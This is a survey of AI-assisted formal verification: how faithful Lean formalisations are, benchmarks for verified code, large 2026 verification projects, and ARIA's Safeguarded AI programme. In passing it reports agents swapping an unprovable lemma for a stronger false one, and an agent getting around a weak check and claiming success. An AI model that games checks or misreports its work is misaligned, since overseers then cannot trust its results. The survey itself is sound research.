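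Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. They checked two passages by hand, which took a long time, so their study doesn't measure how much of the paper the Lean code supports. Based on a preliminary examination, they also expect that a closer look would find mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

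The reply is consistent with everything the study found, and it leaves the theorem better supported than the paper. Confidence in the theorem depends on the Lean proof and on the translation of the official problem, which is short enough for many experts to read. An anonymous commenter on the Computational Complexity post thought a mistake in that translation was more likely than a bug in Lean, and presumed that people had already checked the translation. The paper needs the same peer review it would need without any Lean code.

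Safety planners mostly need the theorem, and its proof doesn't have to follow anyone's written argument. If a proof shows that a program never leaks a password, it matters a great deal that "leaks" is defined correctly.

### Measuring faithfulness

Experts are the usual standard for judging whether a translation is faithful, but they make mistakes too. Asher and colleagues cite *miniF2F-Lean revisited* (2025), which found mismatches in more than half of miniF2F's human-written statements. The original problem can also be ambiguous. According to a passage discussed on Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, many problems in one database are open-ended, so an expert still has to decide whether a verified proof answers the intended question.

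Another method is to compare a translation with a trusted reference by proving each from the other. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version called BEq+, which tries several Lean tactics. If BEq+ succeeds, the two statements are logically equivalent, but the translation may still be right if it fails, because the search may have run out of time. For this reason, Chen and colleagues replaced BEq+ with a model judge when they tested translations of research theorems.

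Equivalence testing has a less obvious weakness. Bastounis and colleagues point out that "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true but mean different things. A prover strong enough to prove both could also derive each from the other, so the test would count them as equivalent. The test therefore works only with a prover that is too weak to prove either statement by itself.

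Test statements avoid the need for a single trusted reference. ShadowBench, which Chen and colleagues also describe, uses a set of simpler statements that together pin down the intended claim. A translation passes if it implies each of these statements and they jointly imply it. Definitions can be checked in a similar way. For example, someone who has defined "even" could try to prove that 4 is even and 5 is not. With the faulty definition in which r may be any real number, the second proof would fail. Such tests catch only the mistakes that their author thought of.

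In back-translation, a model turns the Lean code into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation may itself be unfaithful, so somebody still has to check it. This method could also easily miss the subtraction error. A model reading `a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 + c ^ 3 - 3 * a * b * c ≥ 0` would probably write down the original inequality and might not mention how subtraction works on natural numbers.

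Model judges are the cheapest way to check whether a translation is faithful, and they have the clearest error rate. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Asher and colleagues report a test on university textbook statements that accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models agreed that it was faithful. This rule matched the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of audited cases. For one agent in the test, the share of translations that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share accepted as faithful.

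A large project in 2026 shows how badly AI judges can do. Meta announced that its agents had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and it relied mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning. The project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Jack McCarthy read that part of the library and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Other experts found theorems whose conclusions the code had assumed. According to Asher and colleagues, the judge had given top marks to a circular argument.

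Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could get every translation right. A textbook might define a number as the least n for which some polynomial equation has no solution, without showing that such an n exists. Deciding in general whether it exists is harder than the halting problem, which is predicting whether a program will ever stop. Lean's library returns 0 as the least element of an empty set, so a careless translation compiles whether or not the number exists. The result is sound for the worst case, but it is little evidence of how well models translate ordinary mathematics. People have no general method for such questions either, and a careful translator can add the existence of n to the theorem as an assumption.

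### Accuracy since 2022

Wu and colleagues found in 2022 that about a quarter of machine translations of competition problems were correct. The Gemini model behind AlphaProof reached 60%, though on a different set of problems.

Chen and colleagues tested two open general models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 143 theorems that are much harder to state formally, taken from recent papers in theoretical computer science. They ran the models in a general coding tool and then in their own system, Turing Agent, which makes the model search for existing definitions, write the statement, and compare it with the original text before submitting it. A newer general model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each formal statement was faithful to the original.

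| Model | Faithful, in Claude Code | Faithful, in Turing Agent | Compiled, in Turing Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 40.6% | 57.3% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 61.5% | 99.3% |

Almost all the statements compiled, but about four in ten were still wrong. Better checking more than doubled DeepSeek's score without any change to the model, so planners can raise translation accuracy by spending money on tools and procedure, even if general models stay the same. However, the judge was another model, and its error rate was not reported.

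The most direct test of dependence would compare these models with a small one trained only to translate. Small translators exist, such as the one that supplied Goedel-Prover-V2 with problems, but Chen and colleagues ran only general models, so we don't know how a small translator would do on the same 143 theorems. Since research theorems often need new definitions, a translator trained on contest problems would probably do much worse than the general models. If it came close to them when given the same tools and checks, a planner could keep using it unchanged and disregard this dependence.

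### Formalising a whole paper

A research paper can need hundreds of statements that depend on each other. In 2026 several groups built systems to manage this, most of them around a blueprint, a plan that lists every definition and lemma in ordinary language and links each one to its Lean version. LeanMarathon, the system by Zhang and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. One agent reads the paper and writes a Lean file containing every definition and statement, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
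2. A reviewing agent, which cannot edit the file, compares the main theorems with versions that people supplied. If it reports a mismatch, another agent repairs the file, and the review starts again.
3. Working agents each take one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs. They check that the Lean statement says what later lemmas need, then try to refute it with small or extreme cases. Only then do they try to prove it.
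4. If a lemma turns out to be false or badly stated, the repairing agent fixes the affected part of the plan.

The attempts at refutation take little effort and are useful. One agent substituted particular values into an estimate and got 1 ≤ 0, which showed that the estimate lacked a condition. LeanMarathon, running on GPT-5.5, formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, along with about 250 lemmas. Harmonic's Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

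Larger projects have relied more on people. Lu and colleagues formalised a theorem about when two sets of matrices give the same matrix-product states, which physicists use to describe chains of quantum particles. In the first round, the AI agents added a condition that most such matrices can't satisfy. The resulting theorem was correct but covered far fewer cases, and many later lemmas depended on the extra condition. The agents also replaced an exact comparison at every chain length with a comparison as the length grows without limit.

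Lean accepted these versions, and the human reviewers found the faults by reading the 150-page blueprint six times. They told the agents which statement was wrong but not how to fix it, and the agents made the corrections. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in work on this scale is keeping the formal statements true to the intended mathematics.

Numina Fuse, the system by Asher and colleagues, began with the same kind of supervision. Its largest project is the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, according to which a closed and bounded set that contains a unit segment in every direction must have dimension three. From May to early September 2026, mathematicians wrote and reviewed statements while agents proved them. One reviewer noticed that an agent had replaced a lemma it couldn't prove with a stronger one that nobody could prove. People later found three similar errors.

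For the last two weeks, one contributor left Fuse and directed a group of agents running Claude Fable 5.1, a new model at the time. The agents wrote up to 288,000 new lines in 12 days. They also found errors that earlier reviews had missed. In one proposition, the Lean version made the impossible assumption that a family of thin tubes exactly fills a flat box. A theorem with an impossible assumption is automatically true, so the proposition was of no use to the project until the agents repaired it.

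| Project | Lean code | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| LeanMarathon, paper on irrational sums | 8,513 lines | $257 |
| LeanMarathon, paper on primitive sets | 14,592 lines | $813 |
| Matrix-product states, main theorem | about 62,000 lines | about $5,500 |
| Matrix-product states, with the wider library | about 227,000 lines | $20,206 |
| Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions | about 650,000 lines | not reported |

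These costs leave out the reviewers' time, which may soon matter more. Asher and colleagues calculate that an engineer reading 10,000 lines a day would need two months to read a project the size of Kakeya. They now think people should stop checking every lemma and concentrate on definitions, main theorems and the final release.

Of the 121 manuscripts on theoretical computer science in OpenAI's October collection, 22 had no complete Lean proof. Chen and colleagues used Turing Agent with two DeepSeek models to complete three of these formalizations, one of which took 108 auxiliary results. This is evidence that a cheaper open model can finish what a stronger one started, but OpenAI's files already contained many of the definitions and lemmas. One of the three manuscripts concerns number systems of positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself often enough gives 0, but its Lean theorem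 covers only characteristic zero, where that never happens. OpenAI had already proved the main step of that case.

People can review formal statements in place of a strong general model if they have little to read. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that finds what they need to check. It starts from a main theorem and keeps every definition that could change the theorem's meaning. It leaves out whatever appears only inside proofs, since the kernel checks those, and assumes Mathlib is correct. For a theorem about Brownian motion, the random movement of a particle, the tool cut the number of items to review from 227 to 14. An expert could check those in a few hours, and a planner could pay for that even if general models never improved.

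The tool helped much less on a project about digital signatures, where it removed only 27% of the items on average. For one lemma, a reviewer would still have to read 18 of the 25 items. Proofs about signatures and proofs about software both consist largely of new definitions, so this result is probably closer to the work a safety planner would have to budget for.

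## Writing and proving software: Dafny, Verus and Lean

Proofs about software depend heavily on their specifications, and an engineer can easily leave out a requirement that seems too obvious to mention. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order. This program meets it:

```lean
def lazySort (xs : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem lazySort_ordered (xs : List Int) :
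    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no element is larger than any later one. `lazySort` ignores its input and returns the empty list, which has nothing out of order, so Lean accepts the proof. The missing requirement is that the output be a rearrangement of the input, which Lean writes as `Perm`:

```lean
(mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (mySort xs).Perm xs
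```

Weaker repairs would leave other gaps. If the specification required only that the output have the same length as the input, the program could return a list of zeros. If it required only the same set of values, the program could drop duplicates.

### Loop invariants

Someone also has to write the program and prove that it meets the specification. Many verification tools need annotations, facts that the programmer adds to the code to guide the proof. The most important kind is the loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and remains true after every pass.

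Insertion sort, for example, works through an array from left to right and moves each new element back to its proper place among the earlier ones. In Dafny, its main loop could begin like this:

```dafny
while i < a.Length
  invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
  invariant forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < i ==> a[j] <= a[k]
  invariant multiset(a[..]) == old(multiset(a[..]))
```

The invariants are that `i` stays within the array, that the first `i` elements are in order, and that the array still holds the elements it started with. Dafny checks that they hold when the loop starts and that each pass preserves them. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the array, so the whole array is in order and the program meets the full specification.

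An inner loop moves the new element to its place. It needs a subtler invariant, because the front of the array isn't in order while the element is moving. The programmer has to notice that every pair of elements there is still in order, except possibly the moving element and an element to its left. Finding this invariant takes a small idea, much like strengthening "the sum is a perfect square" to "the sum is n²" in an induction.

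### How much the solver does

Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) turn code and its annotations into logical conditions and pass them to an SMT solver. The model must write the program and its invariants, and sometimes a hint or a lemma, but the solver does most of the proving. In Lean, the model must also write the proof, though tactics such as `grind` can complete routine parts. Lean programs usually use recursion instead of loops, so the model must choose a claim to prove by induction, which plays the same role as a loop invariant.

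*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how long a correctness proof can be, even for a short function. The function searches a list in which one number appears once and all others appear twice, and returns the number that appears once. The Lean proof takes six lemmas and more than 130 lines. One lemma shows that a helper function in the program counts copies of a number in the same way as Lean's own `count`. No library could contain that lemma, because the helper exists only in this program.

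Lean has two advantages in return. When a proof fails, Lean displays exactly what remains to be proved, while an SMT solver may report only a timeout or a generic counterexample. Lean also requires its users to trust only a small kernel, while Dafny's users must trust its translation into logic and a large solver.

The cleanest comparison uses AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms with matching specifications in all three languages. Li and colleagues cite results for Gemini 3 Flash, which verified 40.3% of the algorithms in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Its success rate was about five times as high in Dafny, where a solver handles most of the proof, as in Lean. A planner with only weak general models could therefore get more verified code from Dafny than from Lean, but would have to trust more software.

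### DafnyBench and the vericoding benchmark

DafnyBench, from 2024, contains 782 programs. Its task is to complete missing annotations, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Claude 3 Opus led in June 2024 with 68%. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) report in *A benchmark for vericoding* that Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% by September 2025. They also highlight a rise from 68% to 96%, but the 96% counts every program that at least one of several models solved. The best single-model score rose by 21 points.

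Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" for a harder task, in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. On most tasks, they gave each of nine general models five attempts and showed it the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Specifications | Best single model | At least one model |
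|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The Lean scores leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, which Bursuc and colleagues report separately. They suspect that models do badly in Lean because their Lean training data is mostly mathematics. The models also had only five rounds of feedback, so they got the proof state far less often than a person would.

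In one experiment, Bursuc and colleagues added an ordinary-language description to each formal specification, and the models did no better. Understanding English may therefore matter little once a good specification exists, which favours a narrow prover. But when they inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

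### The audit of CLEVER

Two Lean benchmarks from 2025, CLEVER with 161 problems and VERINA with 189, give the model an ordinary-language description and require it to write the specification as well. CLEVER accepts the model's specification only if the model can prove it equivalent to one written by a person. When CLEVER appeared, the best system completed one problem.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that three coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, found errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the error was a mistake in writing Lean, such as using "and" where "implies" was needed. A sorting specification with this mistake might require that, for every number i, position i + 1 exists and the element at i is no larger than the next one.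 No program can satisfy that, because lists are finite.

Another four problems were impossible because of defects elsewhere in the benchmark, and two of these depended on open conjectures in number theory. In 13 more, the description allowed a sensible reading that differed from the official one, so the benchmark would reject a good specification. The equivalence test can also pass bad specifications, because it counts all unsatisfiable specifications as equivalent, whatever they were meant to describe.

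Under CLEVER's own rule, the best agent completed 59 of the 161 problems. When Sosso and colleagues instead accepted specifications that the agents judged to be valid interpretations, Claude completed 151 of the 157 feasible problems. They inspected Claude's work and found its judgements reliable, but the agents still helped grade their own specifications.

Proving a program correct often did not reveal an error in the specification. Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 problems with a flawed specification or helper definition. It did so most often when the flaw weakened the specification, as in the sorting example, because a weaker specification is easier to meet.

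### Do mathematical provers transfer to code?

An earlier experiment by Sosso and colleagues compared agents with a specialised prover on VERINA. They supplied the specifications and programs, so each system only had to write proofs. On the 183 problems that had no errors, the results were:

| System | Kind | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Numina's agent | general model with tools | 159 |
| Claude Code | general model with tools | 136 |
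| Aristotle | Harmonic's prover, with search | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover, 72B | mathematical prover, one attempt | 34 |
| grind | Lean tactic, no model | 33 |

The gap between the agents and Kimina-Prover overstates the advantage of general models, because Kimina-Prover had only one attempt at each proof and received no error messages from Lean. Kimina-Prover's near tie with `grind` on code is more informative, because in an earlier test on miniF2F, the 72B Kimina prover scored 52.9% with a single attempt, about 20 points above `grind`.

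Li and colleagues offer three reasons why training on mathematics transfers poorly. Textbooks and online discussions explain how people prove theorems, but almost nobody has written about how to prove that a particular program meets its specification, so models have little text from which to learn how to divide such a proof into lemmas. Each program also defines its own functions, and Mathlib has no lemmas about them. Finally, proofs about code need different tactics, with more induction over lists and less algebra.

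The shortage of explanations should hurt general models too, and it seems to. Li and colleagues gave five general models and four mathematical provers 128 attempts per problem on VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri. The general models wrote whole proofs without feedback. On each benchmark, the best general model did slightly worse than the best mathematical prover. Training on mathematics therefore gave a small advantage, but neither kind of model solved more than about a quarter of the problems in any benchmark.

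### A small prover trained on code

Li and colleagues then trained Goedel-Code-Prover, a prover with 8 billion parameters, specifically for code. It splits a goal into lemmas and proves each one, using Lean's errors to correct its attempts. A false lemma can make the rest of a proof look easy, so the system tests every proposed lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs and rejects the whole split if any lemma fails. Lean must also confirm that the lemmas together imply the goal.

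Among the splits that pass, the system gives higher scores to those whose lemmas have simpler statements, measured by the number of logical and program operations. For example, the goal for the function that finds a single number has 18 operations, and one split gives lemmas with 7 and 8. The score depends mainly on the larger lemma, so this split scores at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. A split with a lemma as complicated as the original goal scores zero.

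Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of the 427 problems in the three benchmarks, compared with 23.8% for the best mathematical prover. Li and colleagues caution that the systems had different amounts of computing. Goedel-Code-Prover could spend 30 minutes on each problem and try up to 128 corrections per lemma.

Much of the gain came from the new procedure. On VERINA, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of problems when it wrote whole proofs and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro chose lemmas for it to prove. The trained prover, which chose and proved its own lemmas, reached 68.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open general model with 120 billion parameters, rose from 20.1% to 44.9% with no additional training. A planner could make the same improvement to a frozen model.

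The prover still depends heavily on general models. It started from Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 432,000 training examples. GPT-5.2 also translated the 5,000 practice problems into Lean. Li and colleagues didn't attempt a training run without frontier models, and they say their GPT-OSS result can't substitute for one.

Training on proofs may also help with ordinary programming, which would worry a planner who wants provers to stay narrow. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, retrained DeepSeek's 7B prover to criticise draft programs written by a general coding model. With this criticism, the coding model solved 39.4% of the problems in one benchmark, against 36.6% with an established feedback method and 20.6% with no feedback. The gain over the established method is small, and could come from the retraining alone rather than the prover's knowledge of Lean.

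### General agents on benchmarks and on Rust code

In October 2026, a team mostly from Amazon Web Services reported much higher scores for a general model with no additional training. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Fable 5 agents pass lemmas to other copies of themselves. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. The table compares the system's results on the first three benchmarks with the best results Li and colleagues recorded for each kind of prover. The fourth benchmark, NTP4VC, is a set of 600 proof tasks from existing verification projects, and its earlier scores come from another study.

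| Benchmark | General models, no tools | Mathematical provers | Goedel-Code-Prover | Fable 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 19.6% | 24.3% | 68.8% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 23.6% | 25.5% | 54.0% | 79.0% |
| AlgoVeri | 18.2% | 23.4% | 62.3% | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 1.7% | 3.0% | not tested | 99.5% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others. It counts a problem as solved if the agents proved or disproved the statement, and its CLEVER score covers only the 143 problems that worked in a newer version of Lean. Goedel-Code-Prover's random tests also found counterexamples to 47 statements, and counting those raises its total on the first three benchmarks from 62% to 73%. That is strong for a model of 8 billion parameters, though still well behind the agents. The table leaves out two company systems that also did well on VERINA. Harmonic reported that Aristotle proved 84.7% of the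 problems, or 96.8% counting those it proved false, and Logical Intelligence reported a score of 100%.

Most of these benchmark problems concern a single small function, so Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test. An agent wrote Rust solutions to programming-contest problems, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. This is closer to real software because the proofs must account for the limits of the machine. For example, if a program adds two large integers, the prover must show that the sum never exceeds the largest number its integer type can hold.

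Another agent wrote 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 of these programs. The Fable 5 agents proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 specifications within 30 minutes each. They proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases, but 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an agent wrote them and random tests catch only some errors.

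Ganguly and colleagues didn't test Fable 5 using Lean without their system, so it is unclear how much the system contributed. The July 2026 paper *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* suggests that an ordinary coding tool may be enough. It reports that Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, outperformed systems with hand-designed proof strategies when given whole lemmas in Coq, another proof assistant.

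On current evidence, general models with tools beat open mathematical provers on code by a wide margin, but training a small model specifically on code closes much of the gap. Nobody has compared the two approaches with equal computing power. If general models stopped improving at their early-2026 level, a prover like Goedel-Code-Prover could still verify small functions. It is much less certain that such a prover could verify a large system, because the large projects of 2026 relied on frontier coding agents.

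### Large verified systems in 2026

Two researchers directed Claude agents to verify the kernel, or core, of xv6 on RISC-V processors. xv6 is a small version of the Unix operating system that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the agents ran for 2,153 hours and the researchers sent 6,058 prompts. Both figures are minimums because Claude Code had deleted some of the older records.

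Most prompts were short requests, such as finishing the proof for one function. In the long ones, the researchers told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one that it had proposed. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting computers cost extra. That is very low for a verified kernel, but it excludes the salaries of two experts, and the flat subscription price doesn't reflect how much computing the agents used.

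Other projects divided the work similarly. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs, in 39,000 lines of Lean. A borrow checker rejects programs that could use the same data in conflicting ways. According to Lean FRO, Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while new proof strategies still needed human insight.

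In a smaller project, ten agents built a small programming language in one weekend, with five verified optimisations and 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines of Lean. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* that he wrote none of the code, but that when an agent got stuck, he told it to read the documentation for `grind`.

Researchers can also use existing proofs to estimate how much expert work AI could replace. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested an automatic prover on theorems about the seL4 kernel. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. In a simulation where experts wrote the opening lines of each proof and the prover finished it, the prover saved an average of 71.1% of the effort. The simulation treats every line as equally hard, although the opening lines of a proof may contain its main idea.

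Verified programs can still contain serious errors. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a language that, like Dafny, relies on automatic solvers. It estimates that agents cut the cost of this level of assurance by a factor of 20 to 40. Yet one encoder for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, was correct for only one set of parameters. In another program, the agents had transposed part of the procedure for deriving keys, and the code still passed every proof. Another agent got around a weak check and reported success. To find errors that the proofs didn't catch, developers had to run the software on known test data, connect it to other implementations, and have people review the specifications.

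## Stating safety properties of the real world formally

A specification for a sorting function describes only its inputs and outputs. Safety planners often care about the effects of a system's outputs, such as whether a controller's commands black out a city. Proving that they won't requires a prover, but also a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, a statement of the property in terms of that description, and evidence that the description fits reality.

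Suppose a warehouse cart travels at 2 metres per second and must never hit a wall. In the model, braking slows the cart by 1 metre per second every second, so it stops within 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres. If the program always brakes when the wall is 2.5 metres away, a short proof shows that the cart never touches it. On a wet floor the brakes might work half as well. The cart would then need 4 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 1.2 metres per second. The proof would still be valid, but it assumes the braking rate of a dry floor.

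A more cautious model allows any braking rate from 0.4 to 1. The program must then start braking more than 5 metres from the wall, and the proof covers wet floors too. The cart works more slowly, and someone still has to measure the brakes and check that nothing on the floor, such as spilled oil, lowers the rate below 0.4.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI systems. It defines a system as guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence others can check that the system meets the specification within the model. The evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

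Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | machine-learned source of causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | standard set of tests |
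| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for limited properties | randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | models proven to be sound simplifications of physical law | logic, with neural networks standing for some concepts | automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | none, because the property holds in every possible world | parts that AI writes and people audit | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
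| 6 | | hand-written, for comprehensive properties | sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

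They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A Lean prover can help at levels 9 and 10, but a better prover doesn't make a world model more accurate.

One of their footnotes shows how to calculate how much an inaccurate model weakens a safety guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The proof is equally good in both cases, so the higher bound comes entirely from a more accurate model of the world.

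People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include a set of possible behaviours, rather than a prediction of what a person will do, and that the verifier check the system against every one. If the set includes stepping directly in front of the cart at any moment, no braking rule can guarantee that it never hits anyone. The owner would have to fence off the cart's lane or accept a weaker property.

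### A machine that nobody can enter without credentials

Tegmark and Omohundro's login example, which Dalrymple and colleagues repeat as an easy early target, has a short specification. A first attempt in Lean might read:

```lean
∀ t u, SessionOpen t u →
  ∃ s ≤ t, ∃ c, Entered s u c ∧ Valid s u c
```

A specification for a login system might require that if user `u` has an open session at time `t`, someone entered a credential `c` that was valid for `u` at or before `t`. Suppose a user logs in at nine and logs out at ten, and an attacker opens a session as that user at eleven without a password. The specification still holds, because someone entered a valid password at nine. Also requiring that the user has not logged out since the valid entry fixes this.

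The world model here is a threat model, a description of what an attacker can do. For example, the attacker might be able to send any messages over the network, in any order, but not open the computer's case or alter its memory. A proof then covers every sequence of messages, including those nobody thought to test. Whether real attackers stay within these limits is an empirical question. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change.

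Even the repaired specification lets in a thief who has stolen a password, or a stranger who guesses one. If the password is a random six-digit code and the machine locks after five wrong guesses, a stranger has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting in. People don't choose codes at random, though, so the real chance depends on which codes they tend to choose.

### A DNA synthesiser that cannot make listed pathogens

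A DNA synthesiser makes a DNA molecule from a sequence of letters. If the sequences of dangerous pathogens are on a list, the mathematical part of the guarantee only requires comparing text. The specification might require that the program never send the hardware a sequence that shares a run of, say, 50 letters with any sequence on the list. Proving that a program obeys this rule requires no biology.

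Writing the list and the rule requires knowledge of biology. A list of known pathogens leaves out new ones. A sequence can differ from a listed one in many letters and still produce the same protein, so exact matching may miss it. Looser matching would refuse more harmless orders.

| | Login | DNA synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No sequence of messages in the threat model opens a session without a valid credential | The program never sends the hardware a sequence that matches the list |
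| Empirical | The memory and processor work as modelled, and users have kept their passwords secret | The list covers the real dangers, and the hardware makes only what the program sends |
| Value judgement | How likely a lucky guess may be, and whether administrators may bypass the password | How many harmless orders to refuse, and which laboratories get exemptions |

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much more ambitious version, in which an AI would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. The theorem would depend on a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so the proof would be only as reliable as the science behind that model.

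### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple put the framework into practice at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a "gatekeeper" that would control which AI systems people could deploy for critical tasks:

1. Fine-tuned frontier models help experts write a mathematical model of the setting and a safety specification. People review every change, as programmers review code.
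2. Developers train an AI controller for the task in a way that makes it easier to verify.
3. Another fine-tuned model searches for a proof that the controller's chance of unsafe behaviour stays below a limit, for every plausible starting condition.
4. Operators deploy the controller only if a small, formally verified checker accepts the proof.

Dalrymple gives an example of a specification. In simplified notation, it is

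P( ∃v: Harmed(v, AI controller) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, do nothing) ) < 10⁻⁴.

One possible safety property is that the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed, in the same circumstances, if it had done nothing. If the AI runs a power grid and a storm would have cut off a hospital anyway, that harm doesn't count against the AI. But if the AI saves ten people and harms one who would otherwise have been fine, that harm does count, and it counts as much as harming a thousand. These are ethical choices, and "harmed" still needs a definition.

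The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. Dalrymple wanted applications such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, where scientists already understood the basic processes and the difficulty was the number of interacting parts. He hoped success would persuade countries to use the most powerful AI only through gatekeepers. ARIA (2024) offered £3.5 million in the first funding call.

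In November 2025 the programme dropped its machine learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that he would more likely than not have selected none of the competing teams. He now expected that many of the abilities the teams were meant to develop would "come online soon by default".

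Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, adds in its second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She describes a new emphasis on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the tools, and cybersecurity became the first application. She points to an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

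ARIA, which wanted AI tailored to verification, cancelled the work because it expected general models to catch up without it. The decision bears on whether specialised systems are worth funding, but it rested on one director's forecast, not an experiment. It leaves open how far specialised training could have gone if general models had not improved. Dalrymple also hopes that frontier companies will train their models on ARIA's open-source tools, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. That would make general models better at proving, so the programme isn't trying to keep specialised and general systems separate.

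As of May 2026, the tools were fully funded and the programme was due to finish at the end of 2027, according to Ammann. ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated threat models. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. A firewall is more like the login example than the power grid, because most of the environment relevant to it is digital.

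### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson criticised both Tegmark and Omohundro's plan and Guaranteed Safe AI. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a symbolic model of the physical world complete enough to turn those proofs into strong guarantees about real machines. Engineers formally checked the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But according to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. The proof also didn't rule out a faulty transistor in the computer.

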